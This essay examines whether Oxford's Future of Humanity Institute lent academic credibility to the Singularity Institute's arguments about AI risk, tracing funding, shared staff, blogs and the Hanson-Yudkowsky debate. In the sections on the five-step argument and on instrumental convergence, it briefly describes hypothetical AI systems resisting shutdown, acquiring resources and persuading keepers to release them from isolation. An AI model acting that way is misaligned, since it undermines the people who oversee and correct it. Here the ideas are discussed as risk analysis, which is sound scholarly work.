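# Did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute Lend Academic Legitimacy to the Singularity Institute's Arguments?

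## The two institutes and the arguments at issue

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small American charity that warned, from the early 2000s onwards, that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Between 2008 and 2014 the two institutes shared authors, associates and projects. In the same years, the idea of AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential) moved from self-published web pages into books from Oxford University Press. People dispute how much the Oxford name contributed to this change, and in particular whether it gave SI's arguments credibility they could not have won alone.

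### SI, FHI and GiveWell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started the Singularity Institute (SI) in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Many people called it SIAI, for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was a tax-exempt charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts and it had to file a public yearly return. By its own count, its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people, and its online rationality forum, LessWrong, had more than 100,000 visitors a month.

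SI had a tiny staff. In February 2011 its representatives told Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, that it spent around $500,000 a year. They said it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A fellowship programme cost another $15,000 a month, mostly for room, board and small stipends. Together, the salaries and fellowships came to roughly $406,000 a year.

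SI reported higher expenses in its tax returns, at $644,669 for 2010 and $955,744 for 2011, according to the filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Karnofsky had published the conversation's numbers as rough estimates, and the 2010 figure was probably lower because staff left out the Summit. SI took in $158,891 from its programmes that year, presumably almost all of it from the Summit, which roughly paid for itself. Without the Summit, expenses would have been about half a million dollars. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader with no tie to SI reviewed the returns for 2002 to 2009 and found that the charity relied heavily on a few rich supporters, three of whom gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. The returns also included a theft of $118,803 in 2009, close to a fifth of that year's receipts.

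FHI, by contrast, was part of the university, within the Faculty of Philosophy, and donors looking for its accounts in 2011 had to piece them together from its annual reports. Its first money came from the technology author James Martin, through the Oxford school that bore his name. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, puts that funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), followed by £1.2 million from a second Martin School programme up to 2014. That second grant may explain why the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015.

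The two institutes had similar budgets and staff sizes around 2009. Sotala (2011) compared them in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to decide which to donate to. SI had revenue of $628,000 in 2009, and FHI had about $711,000 for the year to September 2009, according to one commenter's estimate from its annual report. SI paid three salaries in 2008 and 2009, while FHI's research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the period Sotala looked at. FHI later pulled ahead. By April 2014, it had a budget of about £700,000 and paid for 12 staff, according to its academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*.

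FHI began with a broader agenda than AI risk. The notice announcing the institute set out four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. AI appears by name once, next to molecular manufacturing. Much of FHI's work in its first few years was on enhancement, such as drugs or devices that improve memory. Sandberg dates the turn to AI to around 2010 and 2011, when a chapter on AI in a book Bostrom had begun in 2009 outgrew the rest. SI, by contrast, had worked on little but AI since its early years, apart from its teaching on rationality.

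GiveWell, which had no part in either institute, evaluates charities and recommends some of them to donors. Its work on other causes later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a comment on a GiveWell (2010) post, a reader wondered what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the catastrophe. Karnofsky reviewed SI in 2011 and 2012. His reviews are useful because they record what would and would not persuade an outsider at the time.

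### SI's argument

SI's writers made their case many times between 2001 and 2012, in texts ranging from a paragraph to a book. In its simplest form, the case has five steps.

1. *Human-level AI is possible, and may come this century.* Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, write only that it "may" arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by two SI staff, claim "a substantial chance" before 2100.

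2. *Such an AI may improve itself quickly.* In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to raise its own intelligence would, once it had done so, find further improvements that it could not see before. He called the result an intelligence explosion. What matters is whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before: any number of redesigns would then fit inside two years. If each took a tenth longer than the last, ten of them would need about sixteen years and nothing would explode.

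3. *Capable systems pursue goals.* The AI that SI had in mind acts in the world to bring something about. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since both help with nearly everything. (Karnofsky later attacked this step, on the ground that an AI might simply calculate and display options.)

4. *Most goals conflict with human values.* People care about a great many things at once. A system whose goal leaves some of them out has no reason to protect what is missing, and will use it up if that helps. No malice comes into it.

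5. *So a theory of Friendly AI has to come first.* Friendly AI is SI's name for a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with what humans value, and for the theory needed to build one. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, SI's founding text of 2001, set out to describe the design features that such a system would need. Ten years later SI still had open the question of how to build something that can keep rewriting its own source code while holding on to one overall goal. If somebody reached step two before anyone had solved this, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

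Each step depends on the ones before it. If, for illustration, someone gives each of the five a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, they should give the whole argument about 59%. At 70% each, the figure falls to about 17%. That is still an enormous risk if human survival is at stake, so SI did not need certainty. It did need more than a tiny probability, and it accepted this. When Karnofsky refused to back a project on the basis of an infinitesimal chance of success, SI's staff said they agreed with him. The argument therefore rests on middling probabilities for events without precedent. Ordinary readers have no good way to check such estimates, so they will tend to look at who is making the argument.

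Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to SI, thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the Friendly AI problem. He said so in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a May 2011 phone call, and added that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. He also admitted that he knew little about SI's research output. On his account, SI mostly needed a hearing for a problem that few others were raising.

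### Why the argument lacked standing around 2008

Universities paid almost no attention to SI at this time, largely for reasons that had little to do with the five steps. Yudkowsky had no degree and no academic post, and the researchers around him worked for a charity. SI published its main texts itself. *Creating Friendly AI* and a 2004 paper on how to define an AI's goals went straight onto the web, and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, about a million words, appeared on blogs. No outside editor or referee had approved any of this. The clear exception was a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. When Sotala looked up SI's 15 papers from 2008 to 2010 on Google Scholar, he found one citation in total, though he cautioned that the newest papers had had little time to be cited.

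The charity's arguments also resembled science fiction. A machine that outgrows its makers is a familiar film plot, and the charity's name strengthened the association. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician better known for his novels, for the term "Singularity". Being at Oxford did not fully protect FHI from similar reactions. Sandberg remembers that many of its topics, too, once met with "sneers of derision".

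SI's strategy also made it harder for the group to prove itself. A technical group without credentials usually does so by building something that works. SI's staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of this, because generally useful knowledge about building AI might help someone build an unfriendly AI first. A safety group can reasonably hold that view, but it leaves outsiders with very little to judge.

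In a 2011 question to SI's director, under a title that begins *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, one critic claimed, without a survey to support him, that essentially no academics believed SI was doing high-quality research. Still, SI did not act as though he was badly wrong. Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were already trying to place papers in academic venues, and SI's staff told Karnofsky the aim was prestige and engagement with "the broader intellectual community".

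### What a name can lend

Borrowed credibility is the acceptance that a claim gains from the name attached to it rather than from its argument or evidence. The phrase sounds accusing, which is only partly fair, because a name can carry information. According to Sandberg, outside faculty members sat on FHI's appointment panels, and a single fellowship drew over 170 applicants, according to the report that Sotala quotes. Someone chosen this way is probably competent, and it is reasonable for a newcomer to the field to take that into account. But the panel judged the candidate, not whether an AI would rewrite itself in a weekend, and it never assessed SI's staff. The institute's name is even weaker evidence for claims by its research associates, who can use the name but are only loosely affiliated and usually hold no salaried post. Credibility is borrowed to the extent that readers trust a claim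 because of university checks on something else.

A name can bring access, belief or support, and it can bring any one of them without the others.

Access means entry to journals, the press and officials. Suppose a retired engineer writes a paper on why old dams fail, and a journal's editor returns it unread. The engineer then finds a co-author in a university department, and the journal sends the same text to referees, who may still reject it.

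Belief here means higher confidence in the claim. For example, a walker shrugs when a stranger tells him the village well is unsafe. He then learns that the stranger works at the county water laboratory and empties his bottle, although nobody has given him any new argument.

Support means money and staff. A foundation might agree to pay for a local museum's roof only after a national museum signs the application as a partner, even though its trustees' opinion of the local museum's collection may not have changed.

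In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute said it should publish more research because the work would directly advance its mission and improve its credibility, which would help it raise funds and work with the most talented researchers. One commenter on Sotala's comparison said that Oxford's prestige similarly made FHI's message more credible and made it easier for FHI to recruit and raise funds.

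Ó hÉigeartaigh counted among FHI's achievements that it had "helped create legitimacy for" the idea of existential risk reduction. He was speaking for FHI, to a colleague, in a conversation about its need for more money, so the claim deserves some skepticism. Even if accurate, it concerns the field, which can become respectable while one of its charities does not. People who have never heard of SI can also accept the five steps.

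### The world without Oxford

The effect of Oxford's name on the legitimacy of SI's arguments is the difference between the reception they got and the reception they would have got without it. Nobody can observe the second, and it depends on which alternative history we imagine. FHI might have existed but kept its distance from SI, or James Martin might have spent his money elsewhere and FHI might never have existed. The second alternative is easy to imagine, since Sandberg calls it "most surprising" that the institute ever started. Bostrom would still have written about these ideas without FHI. He had published a paper on existential risks in 2002, three years before he had an institute, and he might have written much the same book at another university. Losing Bostrom altogether would be a far bigger change than losing Oxford's name, and an argument that treats the two as the same will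 overstate the name's effect.

The order of events also proves little. If the five steps are sound, one would expect a clever philosopher at Oxford to take them up, and other clever people to do so some years later, whether or not they cared about Oxford. The sequence would look the same if the arguments had gained their credibility from Oxford. Better evidence would be cases that differ in little except the name (similar papers with and without an Oxford author, for instance), statements people made at the time about what had changed their minds, or recognition that came before any tie to Oxford.

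The question has three main answers. The first is that Oxford's name led editors, officials and donors to consider claims they would have ignored from a charity like SI. The second is that Oxford's researchers revised or resisted SI's ideas, so the credit those ideas later earned was due to scholarly work. The third is that recognition came through private donors, online readers and AI researchers who had their own reasons to worry, and would have come without Oxford.

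## The case that Oxford supplied credibility the Singularity Institute lacked

In 2011 and 2012, while the two institutes were still building ties, people at both said that Oxford had something SI needed. The case can start from these statements rather than from guesses about motives.

In February 2011, Karnofsky told SI's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with them, for instance as speakers at the Singularity Summit, but that few endorsed SI's mission. He wanted to see achievements or affiliations that an outsider would recognise. According to Karnofsky's notes, the staff answered that they were seeking academic publication and "also working to gain more prestigious affiliations". Vassar, the president, also wanted to gather well-known experts in a Persistent Problems Group, which would work out what researchers had and had not established on popular but confusing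 subjects such as diet. The group had nothing to do with AI, but SI's staff hoped it would demonstrate their competence on questions where outsiders could check the answers, and presumably that outsiders would then trust them somewhat more on questions where they could not.

In July 2012, SI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, credited FHI with the standing that SI was looking for. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, his answer to a critical review by Karnofsky, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that FHI "is part of Oxford, and thus can bring credibility to existential risk reduction". He listed the results as peer-reviewed papers, books from Oxford University Press, conferences and media appearances. He thought SI had other strengths. It could do research that the mainstream found "weird", and it had unusual ways of finding people, including Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction,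 which had proved surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians and computer scientists.

Muehlhauser had drawn the same comparison before he ran SI. A few weeks after that earlier version, Bostrom said much the same, without having read it as far as Muehlhauser knew. Bostrom saw an advantage in having "one academic platform and one outside academia". Someone inside a university would find it much easier to make academics pay attention, to get postdocs working on the problem, and to get "the ear of policy-makers and media". An outside group could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds and run grass-roots projects like LessWrong. In the remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, Bostrom talks about access and support, but doesn't say that people would find the argument more convincing because it came from Oxford.

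Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the contrast between SI and FHI, because he was asking donors to keep funding SI. Some of them must have wondered why the cause needed two institutes, and a division of labour was a convenient answer. But he had little to gain from admitting, in the same reply, that SI lacked FHI's "university credibility", that it had built up "some bad reputation", or that its subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He is therefore a believable witness on the narrow point that SI's leaders knew they lacked academic credibility and that FHI had it.

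On this view, readers who judged the five steps of SI's argument by who was making it would have found few people with the usual credentials at SI and several at FHI. FHI's researchers took enough of the argument seriously to repeat it under their own names. The two institutes also shared people, events and websites, so a reader could come across SI's ideas with Oxford's name nearby. If institutional names influence readers at all, Oxford's should have influenced some of them. The size of that effect depends on how much credibility each tie could lend SI.

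### Associates, hires and guests

Both institutes used the title of research associate, but at Oxford the title gave prestige to the person who held it. SI instead gained prestige from associates who had a good degree or a post elsewhere, and probably gave them little in return. It encouraged their work by, for example, paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant papers. An SI representative explained in *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* that this bought additional research "with almost no increase in our funding levels". In 2011 SI planned to invite four to eight more associates.

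FHI's title could help its holder more, because the holder could appear in public as an associate of an Oxford institute. But most of the people who held it had careers that did not depend on it. FHI's list of former associates has three names: Peter Taylor, who had spent 25 years in the Lloyd's insurance market; Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher; and Jason Matheny, a technology forecaster who had worked for the World Bank. Their biographies include no post at SI. The list leaves out anyone who was still an associate, so it cannot show whether SI's staff ever held the title, but it contains no evidence that FHI gave the title as a favour to SI.

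Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, was the FHI associate who mattered most to SI. He gave Yudkowsky, SI's founder, a place to publish on a blog that carried Oxford's name, though the two argued at length about the intelligence explosion.

Daniel Dewey is the clearest case of someone moving between the institutes. He was a research associate at SI when FHI hired him in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. The job gave him a salary and an Oxford title. The Oxford Martin School's news item *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) introduced him as the Alexander Tamas Research Fellow at one of the school's programmes. It credited him with "helping to shape global AI research priorities" as a principal author of guidelines that followed a meeting of leading AI researchers. FHI's *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk* reported that he had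 discussed existential risk with Motherboard, a technology news site, after Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published an article on superintelligence that cited FHI's work.

A university website would probably not have presented an unpaid associate of a small charity this way, so the Oxford post probably gave Dewey and the ideas he worked on more access. It may also have given outsiders a small but legitimate reason for belief, since FHI had assessed someone from SI's circle and chosen to hire him. SI itself gained less because FHI now employed the researcher, though Muehlhauser could mention the hire to donors, as he did in his reply to Karnofsky.

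By Sandberg's account, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 for the same kind of work. It had already published his 2010 technical report on "utility indifference", a way of designing an AI so that it does not care whether a particular event happens. His main link to SI was a paper on predictions of AI that he wrote with Kaj Sotala. Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the paper to supporters with "FHI" after Armstrong's name and "SI" after Sotala's. A joint byline could help SI get published, because editors would see an Oxford author, and win donors' support, because donors could see that SI's staff worked with one.

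Carl Shulman, by contrast, was an SI researcher who used Oxford's platforms. In December 2012 he spoke at AGI Impacts, which FHI held in Oxford straight after a conference on artificial general intelligence. His talk was titled "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?", where an emulation is a working copy of a particular brain in software. Few universities would have had an obvious place for that talk. In 2013 he, Armstrong and Bostrom co-wrote a report on AI development races, which appears in a list of FHI's output, *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*. An institute issues its own technical reports, so a reader who took the Oxford name on the cover as a sign of peer review would have been mistaken. That mistake is probably the most direct way any of these ties could produce unearned belief.

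Yudkowsky's own tie to Oxford was older. In 2008 he spoke at a conference there on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics, and his chapter on AI appeared in the Oxford University Press volume on the same theme. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough, describes him as one of several "hitherto disparate thinkers" whom an FHI workshop brought together. The volume's other chapters may have helped his credibility as much as its publisher did. They covered dangers widely accepted as real, such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and readers who came for those would find a self-taught AI researcher treated as the same kind of contributor.

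### The blogs

Far more people encountered SI's founder on a blog than at a conference. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about systematic errors in thinking, in November 2006. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, an early version of the site listed 21 contributors. They included Bostrom, Sandberg and several other FHI researchers, as well as Yudkowsky, Shulman and academics with no stake in AI risk, such as the economist Justin Wolfers. The site's introduction described the forum as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University". A disclaimer lower down stated that the opinions were those of individuals and that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed them.

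Readers noticed Oxford's name and mostly ignored the disclaimer. A notice from the week of the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), listed Yudkowsky among the founders and described the blog as "part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute". In POSIWID's *Overcoming Bias* (2007), another blogger recommended the site as "hosted by" FHI, while admitting that its official agenda was puzzling. A psychology blogger, in *Big Picture Questions for Humanity from ‘Overcoming Bias’*, said it came "from" Oxford's institute. This evidence is small, but it shows that Oxford's name did reach outsiders who were reading SI's founder.

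Oxford had almost no oversight of Yudkowsky's posts on the blog. Hanson, who ran it, had only a loose affiliation with FHI, and would-be contributors sent him a link to an essay they had already written. But a hurried visitor would have seen an Oxford blog with Yudkowsky's name on it.

Yudkowsky posted every day from August 2007 to May 2009, and the posts drew around a quarter of a million page views a month, according to the *Overcoming Bias* page on his own website, where he calls the blog "the econblog Overcoming Bias by Robin Hanson". The posts became the initial content of LessWrong, which launched in February 2009. FHI sponsored LessWrong but contributed very little to it directly, according to the chronology of FHI.

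The case for support is strongest for the blogs. SI's 2011 plan described the rationality community, which had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays, as a critical source of money and talent. FHI's name plausibly helped a new blog look serious. The blog gave Yudkowsky an audience, which moved to LessWrong, and some of its members gave money to SI or went to work there. The first step is the least certain, because FHI's name was on the blog from the start and nobody can compare its readership with and without Oxford. Daily posts by a prolific writer might have attracted most of those readers anyway.

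One reader, the blogger nameandnature (2008), introduced the site to friends in October 2008 as "the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute" and praised Yudkowsky's writing as clear and incisive. The blogger had not decided whether the ideas about the Singularity and Friendly AI were silly, and wondered whether the feeling that they were far-fetched might itself be a bias. A friend had once pointed out the blogger's habit of latching on to someone very clever and adopting that person's beliefs, so the post included a resolution to be careful. It also listed faults typical of a self-taught writer, such as going over old ground and missing the standard objections. The blogger knew of the site's connection to Oxford but did not yet believe the ideas. Admiration for Yudkowsky drew the blogger towards them, and the post does not give the university as a reason.

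### A fringe programme in academic dress

A critic can accept everything so far and draw the harsher conclusion that Oxford made a fringe programme look like scholarship. Much of the material for this charge comes from FHI's own people.

FHI earned its early academic reputation in fields other than AI. According to the online chronology, its most-cited article in 2011 was a 2009 survey of cognitive enhancement. A reader who trusted FHI on superintelligence because it was a productive Oxford institute was therefore relying partly on its work in another field.

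The checks behind the Oxford name also seem to have loosened. Sandberg says that in the early years FHI's researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal, partly because they had to satisfy appointment panels. Ough reports that the pressure to publish in traditional ways fell over time. Looking back in 2024 on what had made FHI work, Sandberg put "credentials" and "mainstream acceptance" among the things it had cared about least, though outsiders assume the Oxford name guarantees both.

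In a 2018 poem about FHI and the university, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom jokes that the staff are superheroes whose costumes blend in with the scholars' gowns, so that "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". Another member of FHI, whom Sandberg does not name, listed "legitimization" among the things the institute had given to those who came after it. BioEdge's news report *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* quotes the institute's farewell message on topics that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" and now occupied AI companies and government agencies.

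FHI seems to have impressed Oxford's philosophers less than it impressed outsiders. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". This account is second-hand and Ough gives no date for it, but it fits what Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told him: the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The critics' best argument is that Oxford's name carried the most weight with the people who knew least about FHI, if the university's own philosophers doubted the work while journalists and donors abroad took the name as a recommendation. The university also accepted the benefits. Its 2021 submission to the REF, the national assessment of British university research, included a case study on Bostrom's AI work, with more than 250,000 copies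 of his book *Superintelligence* sold.

Still, the charge goes too far if it means that FHI contributed nothing beyond Oxford's name. In 2012, Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg published on AI in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, whose editors could have rejected their work like anyone else's. The charge fits FHI's technical reports, talks and blogs much better than its journal articles.

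In print, critics have often targeted FHI and its director rather than FHI's effect on SI's reputation. The sociologist Linsey McGoey mocks the institute's name as grandiose even for an elite university that expects its graduates to hold powerful positions, then turns to a racist email that Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. Neither complaint shows whether FHI made SI's arguments more respectable, since a grand name might just as well have put people off.

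FHI was one of the main centres of longtermism, the view that the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive today. Critics of longtermism object to a claim about value, whereas SI's five steps are claims about what AI will probably do. If the steps are right, even a person who cares only about those now living has good reason to worry. Neither criticism nor defence of longtermism therefore affects whether the steps are right.

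Muehlhauser's reply contains the plainest example of SI using an Oxford author. He wrote that he could not explain much better than Bostrom why preventing human extinction should come before other good causes, and quoted him at length. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. On those figures, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth an enormous amount.

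Muehlhauser relied mainly on SI's own work for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, above all the chapter he had written with Salamon, and sent readers to the Oxford University Press volume for other risks. He quoted Bostrom on why preventing extinction matters. A donor moved by the quotation would have had a better reason to give to some group that worked on extinction, but would have learned nothing about whether AI was likely to cause it.

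### Intentions are not effects

This evidence shows that SI wanted credibility, that FHI had some to lend, and that there were ways for FHI to pass it on. It doesn't show that SI gained much, and some of the same documents suggest that by 2012 it had not.

In the February 2011 conversation, Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed SI. Its staff replied with Thiel and Tallinn, and then offered, as a smaller sign of outside approval, the fact that a friend of their community had got a job on Google's AI team. FHI does not appear in the notes, although *Global Catastrophic Risks* had been out for more than two years and the blogs had been running for nearly as long or longer. The notes are a summary, so Karnofsky may have left out a mention of it. But if SI's staff had thought of the Oxford connection as their best credential, they had every reason to bring it up then.

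The Singularity Institute's August 2011 plan gives the same impression. It describes the Institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, seven months after FHI held its first conference on the subject. It lists FHI as a possible workshop partner, among the things to do if yearly fundraising grew by $500,000. Staff who were relying on Oxford for credibility would surely have given FHI a higher priority.

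In July 2012, SI's director admitted that SI still lacked university credibility. By then, Oxford University Press had published Yudkowsky's work in a book almost four years earlier, FHI's name had been on the blog for more than five years, and Dewey had moved to Oxford. The director may have meant only that SI was not part of a university, which ties to FHI could not change. On a broader reading, he meant that those ties had helped the subject a good deal but had done little for SI itself.

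The ties also have another explanation, which is that people who already agree tend to find one another. Ough recounts that Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who hope to improve human biology radically), years before FHI existed. The 2006 notice about *Overcoming Bias* put Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky under the same label. Shared blogs, guests and hires would be expected in a small circle with common interests, however much Oxford's name impressed outsiders. The association could also have harmed FHI, given the reputation that Muehlhauser admitted SI had.

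The people who discussed credibility in 2011 and 2012 either wanted it or could offer it, and they could not know how much it influenced editors, officials or donors.

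## The case that Oxford researchers revised or resisted the ideas

FHI's defenders can accept that SI gained something from its ties to Oxford and still deny that Oxford merely repeated SI's claims. In their view, FHI's researchers came to the subject independently, kept the parts of SI's case that survived examination, and disagreed in print with the rest. On this account, any credit FHI's work on AI earned was for different or improved arguments, and any benefit to SI was incidental. The dates, citations and open disagreements between the two groups allow a fair test of this view.

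### Who wrote first

Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), predates SI. It defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and estimated when computers would have enough raw power for one. Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to get roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10<sup>14</sup>, based on the retina. The fastest machine of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

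Two years before SI began, Bostrom had published the first two of its five steps, human-level AI within decades and rapid improvement afterwards. He expected human-level AIs to help build better AIs, which would help build even better ones. He also raised the question behind the last two steps, whether programmers could make sure that such machines would not harm people, but only called it contentious and moved on. He thanked Hanson and Sandberg for their comments, seven years before FHI opened.

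On the goals of a superintelligence, however, Bostrom credited SI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ranked roughly by how probable he thought them. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He gave it one short paragraph, with the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. He cited seven works on the prospect of superintelligence, none of them by SI. For further analysis of how its goals might go wrong, he cited only Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9*, a 2001 text that SI had put on its website.

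He leaned on Yudkowsky more heavily a year later. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence's "top goal should be friendliness" and cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cited an informal experiment of Yudkowsky's as preliminary evidence that an AI on an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. Other ideas in the paper look like Bostrom's own. He suggested that people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the machine to estimate what they would think of it after reflecting for a very long time. Yudkowsky built a proposal on a similar idea in 2004, but the two men had known each other for years by then, so the published dates may not show who thought of it first. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Yudkowsky "often corresponded with Bostrom".

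The early papers therefore give some support to the independent-judge view. Bostrom did not need SI to tell him that AI might become superintelligent, and he gave SI credit when he used its work. But the same papers make it doubtful that Oxford was the judge. According to Oxford's own repository, Bostrom was at Yale when *Existential risks* came out. He brought his views to Oxford, and he had been arguing for the first two steps for seven years when he became the director of an institute that might have assessed them. What he and his colleagues did with SI's ideas afterwards therefore matters more.

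### How fast an AI could improve itself

The sharpest disagreement between people at FHI and SI took place on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would outpace everyone else, an event known in these circles as "foom". MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells a venture capitalist that it has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process many times, and emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools do sometimes improve one another in a burst, but he counted no more than three bursts in human history that had substantially changed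 the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gave the nearest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if an UberTool plan is not reasonable, anyone should expect it of a small team of AI minds, or of a single one.

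Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete. Engelbart's software made his engineers somewhat more productive, but it did not change their brains, which did the designing. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the designer itself. When Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as unequal resources or secrets that do not leak, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

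Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the economics but disagreed about whether an AI improving its own reasoning differs in kind from earlier feedback loops. Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that a good team with good tools would not take over, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that redesigns its own reasoning, because nobody had built one. Hanson's other argument, that progress comes from many small insights spread over many people, is harder to answer, since the need for those insights would also slow an AI unless it could produce them itself.

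On this point Hanson, a member of FHI, plainly rejected SI's position, and MIRI printed his case at length. But the title page describes him first as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and only second as a research associate of FHI, and FHI's director, Bostrom, took the other side. Bostrom had written in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years", and he thought reaching human level was much harder than going on from there. As director, he set the direction of the institute. The debate may also have raised SI's standing a little, because a professor with an Oxford title had thought Yudkowsky worth debating for several weeks.

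### Why a capable system would have dangerous goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) covers the third and fourth of the five steps, which explain why a capable system's goals would be dangerous. Yudkowsky had been making this argument for a decade, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published two papers in 2008 on what he called the "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering and said "the underlying idea is the same" as his own. He divided the argument into two theses.

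The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal (the thing it pursues for its own sake) can be. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal may have reason to take what people need, or to remove people who might interfere.

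Philosophers in particular tend to object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answered by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them is moved by them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrowed a character from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. That man may be irrational and still be extremely good at getting what he wants. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't depend on whether morality is objective.

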